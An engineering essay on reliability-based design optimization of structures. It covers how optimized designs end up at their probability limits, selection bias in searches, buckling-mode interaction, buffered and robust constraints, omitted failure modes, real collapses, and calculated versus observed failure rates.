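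Even when minimum sizes stop the optimizer from shrinking some parts of a structure, the design can still end up close to the probability limit. Byun, de Oliveira and Royset (2022), in *S-BORM*, optimized a ten-bar truss whose bars fall into four groups. Two groups ended at the smallest permitted cross-section. The optimizer could still adjust the other two, and it used about 97% of the permitted probability.

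### Optima near the permitted probability

*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) shows the same thing in much larger problems. Each search starts from a solid block, which easily meets the limit on failure probability, and then removes material. Designs that exceed the limit are penalized, but there is no reward for staying far below it. The comparison designs are optimized for the same objective, a weighted sum of average flexibility and volume, without the limit.

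| Structure | Permitted failure probability | With the limit: simulated probability | With the limit: share of block filled | Without the limit: simulated probability | Without the limit: share of block filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple beam | 0.01 | 0.009 | 65% | 0.16 | 31% |
| L-shaped beam | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 28% | 0.0158 | 26% |
| 3D cantilever | 0.01 | 0.012 | 23% | 0.047 | 19% |

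All three constrained designs ended within about 20% of the permitted failure probability. The constraint improves the designs and adds only about 8% to the material used in the L-shaped beam, but it doesn't leave them with a margin.

Moustapha and colleagues describe RBDO as moving the solution away from the boundary of the admissible designs. This is true of the boundary for average loads and strengths, where λ = 1.00 for the bar. RBDO moves the bar to λ = 1.77, which is on a different boundary.

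### What three kinds of optimization do to reserves

Gomes (2010), in *Estudo do Efeito de Incertezas na Otimização Estrutural*, a master's thesis supervised by André Beck, compares deterministic optimization, RBDO and risk optimization on the same structures. Deterministic optimization minimizes cost subject to a fixed safety factor and never calculates a probability, while risk optimization minimizes expected total cost. Gomes solved the risk problem first, then used its safety factor in the deterministic method and its failure probability in RBDO, so both started with the best available information.

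In one example, a load averaging 75 kilonewtons hangs from up to three parallel bars of different materials. The materials have the same average strength, but those with more consistent strength cost more. Strength has a scatter of 10% in material 2 and 5% in material 3, which costs about 5% more than material 2. In the cases below, the bars are ductile and no method used material 1.

| Which failures cost money | Method | Material 2 (cm²) | Material 3 (cm²) |
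| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapse only | Risk optimization | 3.04 | 0.89 |
| Collapse only | RBDO | 3.04 | 0.89 |
| Collapse only | Deterministic | none | 3.68 |
| Collapse and single bars | Risk optimization | 4.07 | 0.11 |
| Collapse and single bars | RBDO | 2.52 | 1.57 |
| Collapse and single bars | Deterministic | none | 3.85 |

The deterministic method removed the second bar in both cases. Its rule adds up the bars' strengths and ignores what happens after one fails, so a second bar only adds to the price. When only collapse costs money, the single-bar design uses 6% less material than the risk optimum and is about 4% cheaper to make, but Gomes reports that its expected total cost is very high. Thickening the single bar helped but never made it as good as the two-bar design. Gomes makes a similar criticism of deterministic topology optimization, which pushes every point of a structure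 to its limit and leaves no reserve capacity or alternative path for the load.

RBDO restored the second bar. When only collapse cost money, it also matched the risk optimum exactly. If another design were cheaper to build than the risk optimum and no more likely to collapse, its expected total cost would be lower, so the risk optimum would not be the best design.

That argument doesn't hold when some failures cost more than others. In the second case, RBDO's limit covered only collapse, so it ignored the cost of losing a single bar. The RBDO design cost about as much to make as the risk optimum but had a higher expected total cost. The thin second bar in the risk optimum provides little reserve. It can carry only about 4% of the average load, so it helps only because the ductile first bar keeps carrying its share after yielding.

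A truss made of two tubes shows more precisely how RBDO redistributes failures. The tubes can yield, or they can buckle, which costs four times as much. Gomes's dimensions and formulas imply the following approximate probabilities:

| Method | Yielding, per 10,000 | Buckling, per 10,000 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk optimization | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| RBDO | 4 | 7 | 11 |

RBDO kept the total failure probability at its limit and saved a very small amount of material by making buckling more likely and yielding less likely. The expected cost of failures rose by about 30%. To prevent this, the designer would need to set a separate probability limit for each failure mode, based on its cost.

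When Gomes gave the deterministic method two separate safety factors, both taken from the risk optimum, it found the same design for this truss. With a single factor, the truss cost more to make and had a higher expected total cost, because the extra margin against one failure mode added material without making the truss safer. Beck and Gomes also found cases where even the best safety factor led to a design that was cheaper to make but had a higher expected total cost. A deterministic search can therefore find a good design, but it depends on safety factors from an earlier probabilistic analysis.

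### How a search selects favourable errors

A design on the limit has no room for error in its estimated reliability. If errors in either direction are equally likely, a single design with a calculated β of exactly 3.8 has about a 50% chance of a true β below 3.8. A search makes this worse because it compares many designs and tends to keep those whose reliability was overestimated.

Suppose ten equally cheap designs all have a true β of 3.6, so none of them meets the target of 3.8. The estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. One design appears to pass if its error is at least one standard deviation above zero, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that at least one of the ten appears to pass is:

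1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ = 0.82

The best-looking design has an estimated β of about 3.91 on average, which corresponds to a failure probability of 4.6 in 100,000. Its true failure probability is 16 in 100,000, more than twice the limit.

Real searches compare designs with different costs and select the cheapest one that passes. Suppose each bar in a row is slightly thicker than the last, with the same independent errors. If their true values of β are 0.1 apart, the cheapest bar that appears to pass misses the target about 47% of the time. If they are 0.02 apart, it misses about 99% of the time, and its true β is typically about 3.58. A finer search finds a cheaper design partly because it includes more bad designs that could pass by error.

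*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. If a decision maker takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate, the result will on average be worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have equal true values and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the others, though less quickly than they first reported. Their 2007 correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. This is a problem for design optimization because the last candidates in a search are usually very similar.

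The selection effect depends heavily on the size of the errors, however. An error of 0.2 in β is plausible for a rough surrogate model but not for a long simulation, and near a β of 3.8 it changes the failure probability by a factor of about 2.2. A Monte Carlo estimate with a 10% error in the failure probability has an error in β of only about 0.025, and choosing the best of ten such estimates would overstate β by about 0.04. Errors that all candidates share, such as a wrong assumption about the steel, don't favour any one design. The selection effect adds to these errors.

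Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. Suppose the engineer expects designs of this kind to have a β of around 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an estimate has the same standard deviation, it gets equal weight, so an estimated β of 3.91 becomes about 3.76, and the design no longer passes. The adjustment is only as good as the engineer's prior expectation, which may be little more than a guess for a new kind of structure.

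Requiring each design to pass a second, independent estimate also reduces the chance of accepting at least one of the ten bad designs, from 82% to about 23%. The chance stays above 16% because an engineer who rejects one design and tests the next is still searching. Alternatively, requiring an estimated β of 4.2 instead of 3.8 reduces the chance that any of the ten passes to about 1.3%, but takes about 7% more steel for our bar.

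### Buckling modes that coincide

Optimization can also make a structure more sensitive to errors that the calculation leaves out. A thin-walled column under compression can buckle by bowing sideways as a whole or by wrinkling locally in its walls. In 1974 the engineer J. M. T. Thompson argued that optimization tends to make such buckling modes occur at nearly the same load, and that this makes structures sensitive to small imperfections in their shape.

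The standard example is van der Neut's column, which consists of two flat plates, called flanges, and webs that do little more than hold them together. Suppose the amount of material is fixed and the distance between the flanges equals their width. Making the flanges 10% wider, and therefore thinner, raises the load at which the whole column buckles by 21% but lowers the load at which the flanges wrinkle by 32%. An ideal column fails at the lower of the two loads, so if imperfections are ignored, the best width is the one at which the loads are equal.

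Real flanges are slightly wavy. Compression deepens the waves and makes the flanges less stiff, which weakens the column's resistance to bowing. Once it starts to bow, the flange on the inside of the curve takes more compression, so its waves grow and it softens further. The column can then collapse at a load lower than either calculated load.

This danger arises only when the two modes interact. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, explains that the flanges alone could carry more load after wrinkling, and that bowing alone would not make the column lose strength. The danger also depends on the column's proportions. Van der Neut found that some ratios of the two buckling loads make the column sensitive to imperfections and others don't.

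In *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) study a simpler column, modeled as a rigid bar on a spring, in which the coinciding failures are buckling and yielding. A naive optimization, which chooses the width and grade of steel so that both failure loads equal the design load, ignores the fact that compression reduces the column's bending strength. With this effect included, their formulas give a buckling load of only 62% of the design load, even for a perfectly straight column.

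A slight tilt would weaken the column further. Even without the effect of compression on bending strength, their equations imply that a tilt of 1 millimetre per metre reduces the strength by about 14% if the column is 10 times as long as it is wide, and by about 20% if it is 20 times as long. For small imperfections, the loss of strength is proportional to the 2/3 power of the imperfection, so workmanship that makes the column eight times straighter cuts the loss only to a quarter.

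When Kouhia and colleagues included imperfections and minimized both cost and sensitivity, the best design used the weakest steel allowed and the thickest column. This is partly because they assumed that the price of steel rises in proportion to its strength.

The main reply to Thompson is that the coincident design may still be the best one, and Byskov allows that this is possible even after imperfections have reduced its strength. In our version of van der Neut's column, making the flanges 10% narrower would separate the two buckling loads, but the column could then carry at most 81% of the ideal load. The coincident design would still be stronger if imperfections reduced its strength to 85% of the ideal load, even if they weakened its neighbours less.

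Some early studies also overstated the danger. Byskov reports that the first analyses of truss columns treated their long members as discontinuous, which exaggerated the interaction. Sridharan found a similar overestimate in early work on stiffened panels. In a family of stiffened cylindrical shells, however, interaction increased the sensitivity whether or not the panels between the stiffeners were stable after buckling.

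Thompson's argument is therefore a better reason to include imperfections in the calculation than to avoid coincident modes. In RBDO, the tilt or waviness would be one of the uncertain quantities in X, and optimization could then determine whether bringing the modes together is worthwhile. If the calculation omits this imperfection, the resulting design depends on strength that real columns don't have.

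### Constraints that add a margin

Some researchers replace the ordinary probability constraint with a stricter one, such as a limit on the buffered failure probability. To calculate it, we rank simulated bars from the worst shortfall in strength to the largest surplus, then count from the worst until the average spare strength of the counted bars is zero. The share of bars counted is the buffered failure probability. It includes all the failures and enough near misses to balance them, so it is never lower than the ordinary failure probability.

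If Y is the load minus the strength and p is the permitted buffered probability, the constraint is that some number γ satisfies:

γ + (1/p) E[max(0, Y − γ)] ≤ 0

The best γ is the value that Y exceeds with probability p. At that γ, the left side is the average of Y over the worst fraction p of cases. Like the quantile check in the previous section, this average changes when the design changes slightly, even if the number of failures in a sample stays the same.

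Our bar with a β of 3.8 has about 7 failures and 12 near misses in 100,000 cases, so its buffered failure probability is about 19 in 100,000. Lowering that to 7.2 in 100,000 requires raising the ordinary β to about 4.03, which takes 4% more steel.

Byun and colleagues set a limit of 10 in 10,000 on the buffered probability in three examples. Each optimized design came close to that limit, just as it would with a limit on the ordinary failure probability, but the ordinary failure probabilities were only 2.7 to 4.4 in 10,000. They also solved the problems with looser and stricter limits. Interpolating between these results suggests that limiting the buffered probability to 10 in 10,000, rather than the ordinary one, added about 1% to the volume of the ten-bar truss and 8% to the cost of a beam propped by a bar.

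*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) prefers this kind of margin to a safety factor because the margin accounts for the distribution of outcomes, though the paper notes that a lower permitted probability of failure also makes a design more conservative. For many common distributions, adding the margin and lowering the permitted probability have similar effects. The buffered probability is about 2.7 times the ordinary one for our bar, and exactly e (about 2.72) times the ordinary one when the tail is exponential. The buffer is more useful when the tail is unusual and some failures are much worse than others.

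The buffered constraint offers little protection against wrong inputs because it uses the same distributions as the ordinary constraint. If the scatter in load and strength is 12% instead of the assumed 10%, the buffered bar has a failure probability of about 39 in 100,000, still five times the target.

Engineers sometimes allow for scarce test data by using a basis value, a deliberately low estimate of a material's strength. This can leave too much margin for one reliability target and far too little for another. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) tests the approach on a bar in tension, using a value that 99% of the material is meant to exceed. The bars came out heavier than necessary when the required reliability was 99%. When the permitted failure probability was one in ten million, the actual probability was orders of magnitude higher.

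Distributionally robust RBDO deals with uncertain inputs more directly, by requiring the design to meet the target for every distribution whose mean and variance fall within a range the designer specifies. *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments* (Kanno, 2021) shows how to turn these infinitely many requirements into a form that ordinary optimization can handle. For normal distributions, a design passes if its average margin is at least κ standard deviations in the worst case, where κ is the β for the permitted failure probability, ε.

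Kanno applied this to two trusses with uncertain cross-sections and a 1% limit on the probability of being too flexible. The amount of material depended on how the range of means and variances was defined:

| Truss | Extra material, narrower range | Extra material, wider range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bars | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 29 bars | 5.2% | 7.8% |

These figures compare the robust designs with designs that ignore uncertainty, so the extra cost over ordinary RBDO would be smaller. Kanno checked the two-bar truss against 10,000 distributions, with a million samples from each. With the narrower range, the highest failure probability was 0.985%, so the robust design was also almost exactly at its 1% limit. This check used the method's linear approximation of flexibility. In a similar check for the wider range without the approximation, the failure probability exceeded 1% for a few distributions.

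The designer may not know the type of distribution either. Kanno's method then requires a much larger κ:

κ = √((1 − ε) / ε)

For a 1% failure probability, κ rises from 2.33 to 9.95. For our target of 7.2 in 100,000, it rises from 3.8 to about 118. The effect on the bar is drastic:

| Requirement at 7.2 in 100,000 | λ | Extra steel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary failure probability, normal distributions, 10% scatter | 1.77 | none |
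| Buffered failure probability, same distributions | 1.85 | 4% |
| Normal distributions with any scatter up to 12% | 2.03 | 15% |
| Any distributions with the same means and 10% scatter | no solution | no solution |

The last requirement has no solution because 118 is far above 10, the highest β possible with 10% scatter. Even at a permitted failure probability of 1%, λ would have to be about 200. These results come from allowing very implausible distributions, including ones with negative strengths. Engineers usually know enough about steel to rule these out, but that means making assumptions about the tail again.

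The cost of a robust design depends mainly on which distributions the designer excludes. If the true distribution is outside the chosen range, the guarantee does not apply. Kanno's version treats only the design variables as uncertain and considers each constraint separately. Neither robust nor buffered constraints cover a failure mode that nobody has listed.

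## Failure modes missing from the calculation

How much harm a missing failure mode does depends largely on whether extra strength would protect against it.

### Two omissions in the steel bar

Suppose the calculation for the bar omits a failure that has a probability of 50 in 100,000 and does not depend on the bar's thickness, such as a truck knocking down the frame from which the bar hangs. The bar with λ = 1.77 then has a total failure probability of about 57 in 100,000, roughly eight times the target. Thickening it to λ = 2.00 cuts the calculated probability nearly 19-fold but the total by only 12%. Thickening the bar further cannot bring the total below 50 in 100,000, so it cannot achieve a β of 3.8.

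Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the mean load is 30% higher than modeled, perhaps because a later owner hangs heavier things from the bar. The scatter is still 10% of the mean. This possibility adds about 1.6 in 10,000 to the failure probability at λ = 1.77, but only about 0.17 in 10,000 at λ = 2.00.

| What the calculation leaves out | Failures per 100,000 at λ = 1.77 | Failures per 100,000 at λ = 2.00 | Reduction |
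| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.2 | 0.39 | 95% |
| A failure that strength cannot prevent | 57 | 50 | 12% |
| A 1% chance of a 30% higher mean load | 23 | 2.1 | 91% |

About 6% more steel (λ = 1.88) would bring the bar with the uncertain load back to the target, even if the designer did not know why the load might be higher.

Many real mistakes fall between these two cases. *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) describes an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, where four roof trusses collapsed two weeks after the hall opened. The snow on the roof weighed about 50 kilograms per square metre, a quarter of the design load. The collapse began in a joint that had 7 dowels instead of 33.

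If strength is proportional to the number of dowels, that joint had about 21% of its intended strength. Our bar would need λ ≈ 4.7, or well over twice as much steel, to have an even chance of surviving a mistake of that size. By contrast, a 1% chance of a mistake that removes 25% of the strength adds about 24 failures per 100,000 at λ = 1.77 and about 3 at λ = 2.00. A margin can therefore protect against moderate mistakes but does very little against very large ones.

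### When an omission leaves the best design unchanged

Köhler argues that the calculation can omit failures that extra strength cannot prevent without changing the best design, because only the slope of the failure probability matters in the cost model described earlier. His example is gross human error, which greatly raises the probability of failure but may be just as likely to bring down a strong structure as a slightly weaker one.

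This holds up well in the worked case, where the best bar had λ = 1.93 and a yearly β of about 4.3. Köhler's condition before simplification is:

C_I (γ + ω + P) = (C₀ + C_I p + H) × (−dP/dp)

The failure probability P appears on the left side because a structure that fails more often has to be rebuilt more often. But γ + ω is 0.05 a year, so if a failure that strength cannot prevent adds 5 in 10,000 a year to P, the left side rises by only 1% and the best λ changes by less than 0.001.

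The argument fails for the uncertain load, because extra strength prevents more failures than the designer thinks. With a 1% chance of a 30% higher mean load, the best λ rises from 1.93 to about 2.05, which takes 6% more steel. If the designer ignored this possibility and chose 1.93, the bar's yearly failure probability would be about 4.3 in 100,000 instead of the calculated 1 in 100,000. Köhler excludes such cases by applying the argument only to failures whose probability depends very weakly or not at all on the design.

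A fixed target causes trouble with both omissions. Suppose a committee takes its target from the best bar in the worked case. That bar has a yearly β of about 3.3 if the committee counts the failures that strength cannot prevent, and about 4.3 if it leaves them out. Either number works if designers count failures the way the committee did. But a designer who applied the target of 3.3 to a calculation without those failures would choose λ = 1.63, which uses 16% less steel than the optimum. A designer who applied 4.3 to a calculation that included them would find no acceptable bar.

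With the uncertain load, a committee that wants designers to choose the best bar must require a calculated β of about 4.6. It can work out this value only if it knows about the error that the designers' calculation omits. Köhler therefore warns that a target from an optimization should apply only to cases similar enough to the one it was derived from.

### A fixed chance of losing any part

Köhler's argument also assumes that the designer can change only the amount of strength. If the designer can also add bars, an omitted cause of failure can change the best number of bars even when it has no effect on the best thickness. Suppose that any bar, whatever its thickness, has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being lost to a cause outside the calculation. A single bar can never reach a β of 3.8, but two bars side by side can, if their losses are independent and the load moves to the remaining bar without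 a jolt. Each bar needs a λ of only about 1.23, because it has to carry the load alone in just one case in a thousand. The pair takes 39% more steel than the original bar.

André Beck introduced this fixed chance in 2020 as the latent failure probability, p_L. It covers failures from causes like gross design errors, bad manufacturing, misuse and unforeseen loads. The engineer assumes that each part has some chance of losing all its strength for reasons its size doesn't affect, without needing to know which cause will occur.

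Rodrigues da Silva, Beck and Torii (2022), in *Effects of epistemic uncertainties on truss topology optimization considering progressive collapse*, applied the idea to a truss with four joints and up to six bars, under a horizontal load averaging 500 kilonewtons. Three bars are enough to carry the load, but the truss then collapses if it loses any of them. With all six, it can survive the loss of one if the others are thick enough. Ignoring ordinary overloads, the chance of collapse is approximately:

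Three bars: 3 p_L

Six bars, any one of which the truss can lose: 15 p_L²

The 15 is the number of pairs among six bars. If p_L is 5 in 10,000, the first formula gives 15 in 10,000 and the second about 4 in a million.

The optimizer looked for the lightest truss with a β of at least 3, which permits a failure probability of about 13.5 in 10,000.

| Latent failure probability of each bar | Main bars in the lightest truss | Weight (kg) | Highest β possible with three bars |
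| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 138 | no limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 140 | 3.43 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 6 | 187 | 2.97 |
| 50 in 10,000 | 6 | 230 | 2.17 |
| 100 in 10,000 | 6 | 336 | 1.89 |

The weight of the lightest truss hardly changes until p_L reaches about 4.5 in 10,000. At that point, three bars can no longer meet the target, so the lightest truss needs spare bars and becomes about a third heavier.

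After that, the weight rises because the damaged truss has to be more reliable. When each bar has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being lost, the truss loses a bar about 0.3% of the time and can collapse in nearly half of those cases while still meeting the reliability target. At 50 in 10,000, it loses a bar about 3% of the time and can collapse in only about 3% of those cases. At 500 in 10,000, even six very thick bars could reach a β of only 1.84, because the chance of losing two bars is too high.

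When Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues minimized expected total cost instead, spare bars became worthwhile only at a much higher p_L. At a p_L of 50 in 10,000, the best truss still weighed about 150 kilograms, and some of its bars were too thin to take over the load if a main bar failed. At 100 in 10,000, it had real spare capacity and weighed 222 kilograms. A sudden collapse in this example cost five times as much as one that began with a single bar failing and gave some warning. Higher collapse costs would justify spare bars at a lower p_L. Silva (2022) also concludes, in a master's dissertation on the same method (*Otimização topológica de treliças considerando o colapso progressivo*), that these transitions depend on the target β or the assumed costs as well as on p_L.

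Nobody knows p_L, which is the weakness of this method. Raising it tenfold, from 1 to 10 in 10,000, makes the lightest truss 43% heavier. The truss example also gives every bar the same p_L and treats the losses as independent, but one bad drawing or careless manufacturing can weaken every bar in the same way. Still, setting p_L to zero is also an assumption, and in this example it always leads to a truss with no spare bars.

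When engineers leave out a failure they could have modelled, the optimizer may make the parts too thin. In *Optimal Design of Non-linear Truss Structures considering Progressive Collapse*, Felipe and Beck optimized a shallow two-bar arch, which can fail by suddenly flipping inside out, known as snap-through. The best bars had cross-sections of about 5.7 square centimetres under a linear model, which cannot represent snap-through, and about 6.9 under a model that can. The second calculation also assumed a cheaper material, which would itself favour thicker bars, so snap-through may not account for the whole difference.

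### What surveys of failures count

Surveys of real failures suggest that omissions and mistakes matter far more than random variation in loads and materials. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, states that most structural failures come from errors in planning, design, construction and use. The probability-based codes he had helped to develop don't take these errors into account.

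The best-known survey is by Matousek and Schneider, who studied 800 cases of damage in 1976, using records from insurance companies. Frühwald and colleagues summarize the results. For 723 of the cases, Matousek and Schneider asked how the people involved had treated the influence that set off the damage:

| Treatment of the influence | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Not considered | 26% |
| Considered incorrectly | 26% |
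| Considered insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered, and the risk accepted | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

Only the first row consists of clear omissions. The next two rows, which total 42%, more closely resemble the case of the bar with the uncertain load, because somebody considered the influence but got it wrong.

Frühwald and colleagues collected 127 failures of timber structures, mostly from Scandinavia, Germany and the United States. They attributed 41.5% to poor or missing design for mechanical loads and another 11.4% to design that neglected effects such as drying and moisture. Mistakes during erection accounted for 14.1% and changes made on site for 12.5%. Loads above those in the building regulations caused only 4.4%. Instability was the most common failure mode, often because bracing was missing or inadequate.

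More recent figures come mainly from Delft University of Technology. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, reports that investigations trace 80–85% of structural failures to shortcomings in the design and construction process. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, find that many studies attribute 60–90% of failures to human error.

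These percentages are much less precise than they look. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, compares 741 Dutch cases from three sources. The main cause was in the design phase in 15% of the cases from a construction newspaper, 26% of the arbitration awards and 61% of the confidential reports. Most of the confidential reports came from building inspectors and structural engineers, who often found mistakes before construction began, whereas newspapers rarely report design mistakes that were corrected that early.

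The recorded causes of failure can also depend on who investigates. Of the 127 timber failures, 18 came from a Swedish testing institute with expertise in wood products. Manufacturing errors in the factory accounted for 16.7% of the causes in those cases, compared with 5.4% overall. Frühwald and colleagues suggest that such an institute is more likely to receive cases where people suspect the product, and that investigators find it easiest to spot errors in their own field.

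Many failures also have several causes. In 44 of the timber cases, the investigators estimated how to divide the blame between two or three types of error. Counting every contributing error in full raises the share for mechanical design from 41.5% to 54.3%.

The collapse of five balconies in Maastricht in 2003, which killed two people, shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one type of error. According to Terwel and colleagues, designers moved a supporting column toward the edge of the balconies for appearance, which required a small concrete ridge under it. During construction, somebody made the lowest slab thinner to save money, so the foundation wall no longer supported the ridge properly. Cracks appeared, and the builders added a steel support with inadequate bolts. The ridge broke and the balconies above came down. Researchers surveying failures could reasonably classify the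 collapse as a design error, a construction error or a failure to investigate the cracks.

"Human error" is an especially broad category. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators often stop once they find it, without asking why a sensible person made the mistake. They want investigators to look at causes such as tight schedules and small budgets for checking. In *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, Ren (2024) used expert judgement to estimate how much such conditions raise the chance of an error.

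For design, it matters more how many of these failures a larger safety factor would have prevented. Frühwald and colleagues cite an investigation in which Walker attributed 90% of failures to causes that higher safety factors could not counteract. Ren and colleagues quote D. E. Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

This is probably too pessimistic. In the largest group in Walker's 90%, which accounts for 36% of all failures, someone misjudged the loads or the real behaviour of the structure. Some of these misjudgements must have been gross, but a thicker bar can survive a moderate underestimate of the load.

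Surveys of failures also miss the mistakes that safety factors absorb. If the mean load on our bar is 30% higher than modeled, the bar with λ = 1.77 still holds more than 98% of the time, and the bars that hold never appear in a survey of collapses. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) covered errors instead of collapses. Of its 275 errors, 39 led to a collapse, while 172 showed up as cracks, leaks, sagging and other signs of distress. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, not all of which lead to failure.

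Some researchers have tried to put human error into the reliability calculation. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, split the design of a concrete beam into small tasks, such as looking up a rule or calculating a formula, and gave each task a probability of error and a distribution for the size of the error. They simulated the whole design process many times and tested the resulting beams against random loads.

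When an experienced designer checked only their own work, a standalone beam failed in 5.2 cases per 1,000, while a beam in a frame failed in 1.1. De Haan and colleagues warn that the error probabilities are quite subjective, so the results are useful only for comparing one case with another.

### Tacoma Narrows, Sleipner A and Tretten

Three collapses illustrate these omissions. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State with a main span of 853 metres, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 68 kilometres per hour. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the Federal Works Agency and concluded in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered.

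The calculation left out how the wind and the moving deck affect each other. Once the deck began to twist, its motion changed the air flow so that the wind twisted it further with each cycle, until the suspenders broke. Steady pressure rises with the square of the wind speed, so a steady wind of 160 kilometres per hour would have pushed more than five times as hard as the wind that day.

A cheaper design had removed stiffness that the bridge needed. The state's engineers had first planned to stiffen the deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges, replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge cheaper and more elegant. The girders were strong enough for the calculated loads, but they left the deck far more flexible than the trusses would have, and their solid sides caught the wind.

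A larger general safety factor would probably not have saved the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Stronger steel or thicker cables would have helped against steady wind, but the deck's twisting could have kept growing until it broke stronger parts too. The bridge needed a stiffer deck with a better shape. Its replacement, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep.

The hollow concrete base of the Sleipner A offshore platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, in August 1991 while a crew was lowering it in the water as a test. The base had 24 cells, and water pressed on the walls where the cells met. One of these walls failed, and the pumps couldn't keep up with the incoming water. Frühwald and colleagues put the loss at about $700 million.

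In this case, the engineers had considered the kind of failure that occurred. They had calculated the shear forces in the walls with a computer model, but the model divided the walls too crudely and underestimated the forces by nearly half. The steel reinforcement at the joints was also badly anchored. Frühwald and colleagues describe the cause as an error in detailing the reinforcement, while accounts that focus on the computer model call it an error of analysis. Surveys could therefore classify the same collapse differently.

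Designers put in as much reinforcement as the calculated forces seem to require, so underestimating those forces removes this reserve as effectively as deliberately cutting it to save money. More or better-anchored steel in those joints would have cost very little compared with the platform.

Only a much larger safety factor would have helped. If the calculated force is 46% too low, the real force is about 1.85 times the calculated one. With an error of that size in its mean load, our bar would fail about 62% of the time at λ = 1.77 and 29% of the time at λ = 2.00. It would need λ ≈ 2.5 to fail less than 2% of the time.

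The third collapse was that of the Tretten bridge in Norway, a truss of glued timber and steel about 150 metres long that opened in 2012. It fell into the river under ordinary traffic in August 2022, with a truck and a car on it. Both drivers survived. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority traced the collapse to a joint in one of the timber diagonals, where a whole block of wood had torn out around the steel dowels.

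Engineers call this block shear. A joint can be safe against bending of the dowels and crushing of the wood around each one, yet still fail because the whole group of dowels pulls out together. The original design had not adequately covered this failure. Frühwald and colleagues had warned 15 years earlier that designing timber joints takes special skills that many engineers lack. Joints played a part in 23% of the timber failures they studied, and more than half of those joints used dowels or similar fasteners.

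It is less clear that economizing had reduced the relevant reserve of strength at Tretten. If a designer sizes a joint only for other failure modes, its resistance to block shear is an incidental result of the dowel spacing and the surrounding wood. The bridge also had too little spare capacity elsewhere to stay up once the diagonal failed.

Whether a larger safety factor would have helped depends on how the designer met it. Using thicker timber and spreading the dowels over a larger area would have made block shear less likely. Packing more dowels into the same area would have made the joint stronger in the calculation, but the extra holes would have left less wood to hold the block in place.

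## Calculated probabilities compared with observed collapses

Because reliability calculations leave out gross errors, we would expect real structures to fail more often than calculated. Engineers commonly say that they do, and a common version of the claim is that observed failure rates are at least ten times the calculated ones. *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter, states that calculated probabilities are much smaller than observed ones because of gross errors. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, from 1985, assumes this gap and examines how best to divide checking effort to narrow it.

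The original data source for this factor of ten is unclear, but one way to reach it is through surveys of failures. If errors outside the calculation cause 90% of collapses, and the calculation is right about the other 10%, the true rate is ten times the calculated one. If errors cause 60%, the true rate is only 2.5 times the calculated one.

However, the surveys only divide collapses among their causes, so they can't show whether the calculation is accurate for the other 10%. If it overestimated the rate of those failures tenfold, the calculated rate would equal the observed rate of all collapses. Testing the claim requires counting collapses and comparing the total with the number calculated.

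### Proske's ratios

In *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (2023), Dirk Proske, an engineer at Bern University of Applied Sciences, makes this comparison for eight types of structure. For each type, he divides the median published failure probability by the median observed collapse frequency, which is the number of collapses per year divided by the number of structures. A ratio above 1 means that structures collapse less often than calculated. The common claim implies a ratio of 0.1 or less.

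| Type of structure | Calculated failures per million per year | Observed collapses per million per year | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.71 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.15 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.47 |
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.66 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.21 |
| Stadiums | 280 | 33 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.31 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.88 |

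Proske gives the stadium ratio as 2.50, but his figures imply about 8.5. Only nuclear plants have a ratio below 1, and that figure is very uncertain. With about 600 plants, a frequency of 23.1 per million means one event every 72 years, so one more accident could change the ratio a lot. Some researchers argue that safety analyses of nuclear plants systematically underestimate how often reactor cores are damaged.

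The common claim may persist partly because people compare collapses with the targets in codes rather than with calculations for real structures. EN 1990's yearly target β of 4.7 corresponds to 1.3 failures per million, and JCSS's usual target of 4.2 corresponds to 13 per million. The observed frequency for bridges is about 90 times the EN 1990 figure and nine times the JCSS figure. For buildings, it is 2.5 times the EN 1990 figure but a quarter of the JCSS figure.

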